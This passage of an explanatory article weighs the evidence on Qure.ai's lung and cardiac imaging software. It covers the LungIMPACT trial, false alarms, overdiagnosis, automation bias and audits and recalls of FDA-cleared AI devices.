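Some of the same researchers changed the later steps in an earlier study. Specially trained radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a same-day CT. With these changes, the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though only 49 patients in the study had cancer. In LungIMPACT, only 172 patients had a CT on the day of their X-ray.

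Woznitza and colleagues describe the lack of benefit as conclusive, which is slightly too strong for the time to diagnosis. Only 558 people had lung cancer, and the confidence interval allows for a typical wait up to 17% shorter, or roughly a week. The result for time to CT is much more precise, and any reduction in that wait must be small.

The trial also can't show whether qXR is useful in other ways, because radiologists could see its marks in both groups, though some of the trial's other data suggest it might be. In 53 of the 558 people with cancer, the radiologist reported a normal X-ray but qXR marked something. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found the X-ray abnormal. Some might have been diagnosed earlier if the radiologist had followed the mark. But the radiologists had access to these marks and still reported the X-rays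 as normal, so the marks would have had to be more convincing as well as correct.

A second trial of qXR in Glasgow measures how long doctors take to decide whether a patient with a suspicious X-ray needs a CT, according to Veeva's *radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung*. That decision comes before the steps that caused most of the delay in LungIMPACT, so even a good result would not show whether patients get treatment sooner.

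LungIMPACT tested X-ray software in England, so its result may not apply to CT software in the US. A patient whose nodule qCT Lung detects has already had a CT, so the long wait for a scan that kept qXR from helping doesn't arise in the same way. As in the trial, though, a faster or better reading helps only if the hospital has the scanners, staff and appointments to act on it. Warier seems to agree, as he said at the launch of Qure.ai's new qTrack that "accuracy alone does not translate into better patient outcomes", according to Imaging Technology News.

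### False alarms and extra work

False alarms take up radiologists' time. In the study that used AI to recheck 25,104 X-rays, the software flagged 5,289 as differing from the radiologist's report, and 99.1% of those flags were unimportant or mistaken. A radiologist dismissed most of them almost instantly and reviewed all 5,289 in less than five hours. That is about six minutes of work for each of the 47 useful findings, which many hospitals would consider worthwhile.

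In the LungIMPACT trial, experts reviewed most of the X-rays on which qXR and the radiologist's report disagreed, and accepted only 18% of the software's nodule marks on them. The rate across all X-rays would be higher, because the experts did not review those on which qXR and the radiologist agreed. But rejected marks were not always meaningless. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 150 of the 5,783 cases with a rejected mark (2.6%), compared with 0.6% of all the X-rays in the trial. Some of the X-rays with rejected marks probably had another abnormality that led to the diagnosis.

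The summary of the LungIMPACT article overstates how often the experts found something that needed action. It gives a figure of 6,750 cases, but nobody reviewed 1,756 of them. The article's table of recommendations gives 4,994, or 19% of the cases reviewed, and most of those were minor enough for a family doctor to handle.

### Extra scans, biopsies and overdiagnosis

If the radiologist doesn't catch a false alarm, the patient may have further tests. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* cites a study at several US centres in which 31.9% of people had further imaging after lung screening and 2.8% had an invasive procedure, such as a biopsy. A lung biopsy can collapse the lung or cause bleeding. In NOTIFY-1, 15.1% of the notified patients had further tests for heart disease, compared with 2.3% of the others, although current guidelines would mostly recommend a statin for them rather than a test.

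Better software could reduce some of these harms. If qCT Lung measures nodules more consistently than a hurried radiologist, fewer patients will need another scan because a measurement error looked like growth. The reader study for a competing program, eyonis LCS, found slightly fewer false alarms with the software than without it. But a program that finds more small nodules will also lead to more scans, and neither trade report gives figures showing which effect is larger for qCT Lung.

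Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms, either because it grows very slowly or because the patient will die of something else first. The patient may lose part of a lung without benefit, and will usually believe the operation saved their life. Nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate their number by comparing the total number of cancers in screened and unscreened groups.

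Estimates of overdiagnosis depend heavily on how long researchers follow participants. An early analysis of the NLST suggested that up to about 18% of the cancers found by CT were overdiagnosed. After several more years the estimate fell to about 3%, because many of the apparently extra cancers had by then appeared in the comparison group too. The lower estimate is reassuring for people who have smoked heavily, but less so for an 80-year-old with heart failure who has a CT for breathlessness, since that patient is more likely to die before a small tumour causes harm.

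qCT Lung could increase overdiagnosis if it finds more of the slow-growing cancers that appear as ground-glass nodules. Guidelines already deal with part of this problem by telling doctors to watch such nodules for years before operating. The protection works only if doctors follow the guidelines, and only if the software gets the texture right.

Calcium scoring has a similar problem, because everyone with a moderate score becomes a patient once they learn it, though most won't have a heart attack in the next ten years, with or without a statin. *Coronary artery calcium score* reports that the ROBINSCA researchers found calcium scoring had no important effect on anxiety or quality of life, compared with an ordinary risk assessment. But the people they studied had agreed to be screened for heart disease, and someone who was scanned for a cough may react differently.

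### Relying on the software too much or too little

A doctor who trusts the software may look less carefully at a scan it has marked as normal. In the LungIMPACT trial, qXR found nothing on the X-rays of 55 people who turned out to have lung cancer. Radiologists still reported an abnormality in 22 of them, so they were clearly not just copying the software. They also read the other 33 as normal, and diagnosis in those cases took a median of 177 days. Some of those tumours may have been invisible on an X-ray, and the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether normal results from the software made the radiologists less careful.

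Woznitza and colleagues also worry about the opposite problem, that radiologists will see so many false alarms that they start to ignore the real ones. The 53 cancers that qXR marked and radiologists reported as normal are consistent with that. Changing the software's cut-off to reduce one problem would worsen the other. Hospitals can monitor both by regularly checking a sample of scans, including some on which the doctor and the software disagreed and some on which they agreed.

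### Audits of cleared AI devices

Like Qure.ai's new programs, many AI devices lack evidence that they improve health. Windecker and colleagues reviewed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized and reported in JAMA Network Open in 2025 that only 56% had a clinical performance study in their public documents. Few of those studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data. In JAMA Health Forum the same year, Lin and colleagues examined 691 cleared devices and found only three whose public summaries reported patient outcomes.

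Companies can reply that the FDA doesn't ask most of them for evidence that their products improve health, and that demanding it would often be unreasonable. This is a good defence of a program that measures a nodule the doctor has already found, since the maker of a measuring tool isn't expected to prove that it saves lives. The defence is weaker for software that searches routine scans for new problems, because the search itself turns more people into patients.

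Recalls are uncommon but tend to come early. Lee and colleagues, also in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA's authorization, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. A recall in this field often means a software update rather than the removal of a product, so the total is a poor measure of how many patients were harmed. Given the timing of recalls, a hospital considering qCT Lung or qCT CAC may want to check the programs' results most closely in the first year after clearance.
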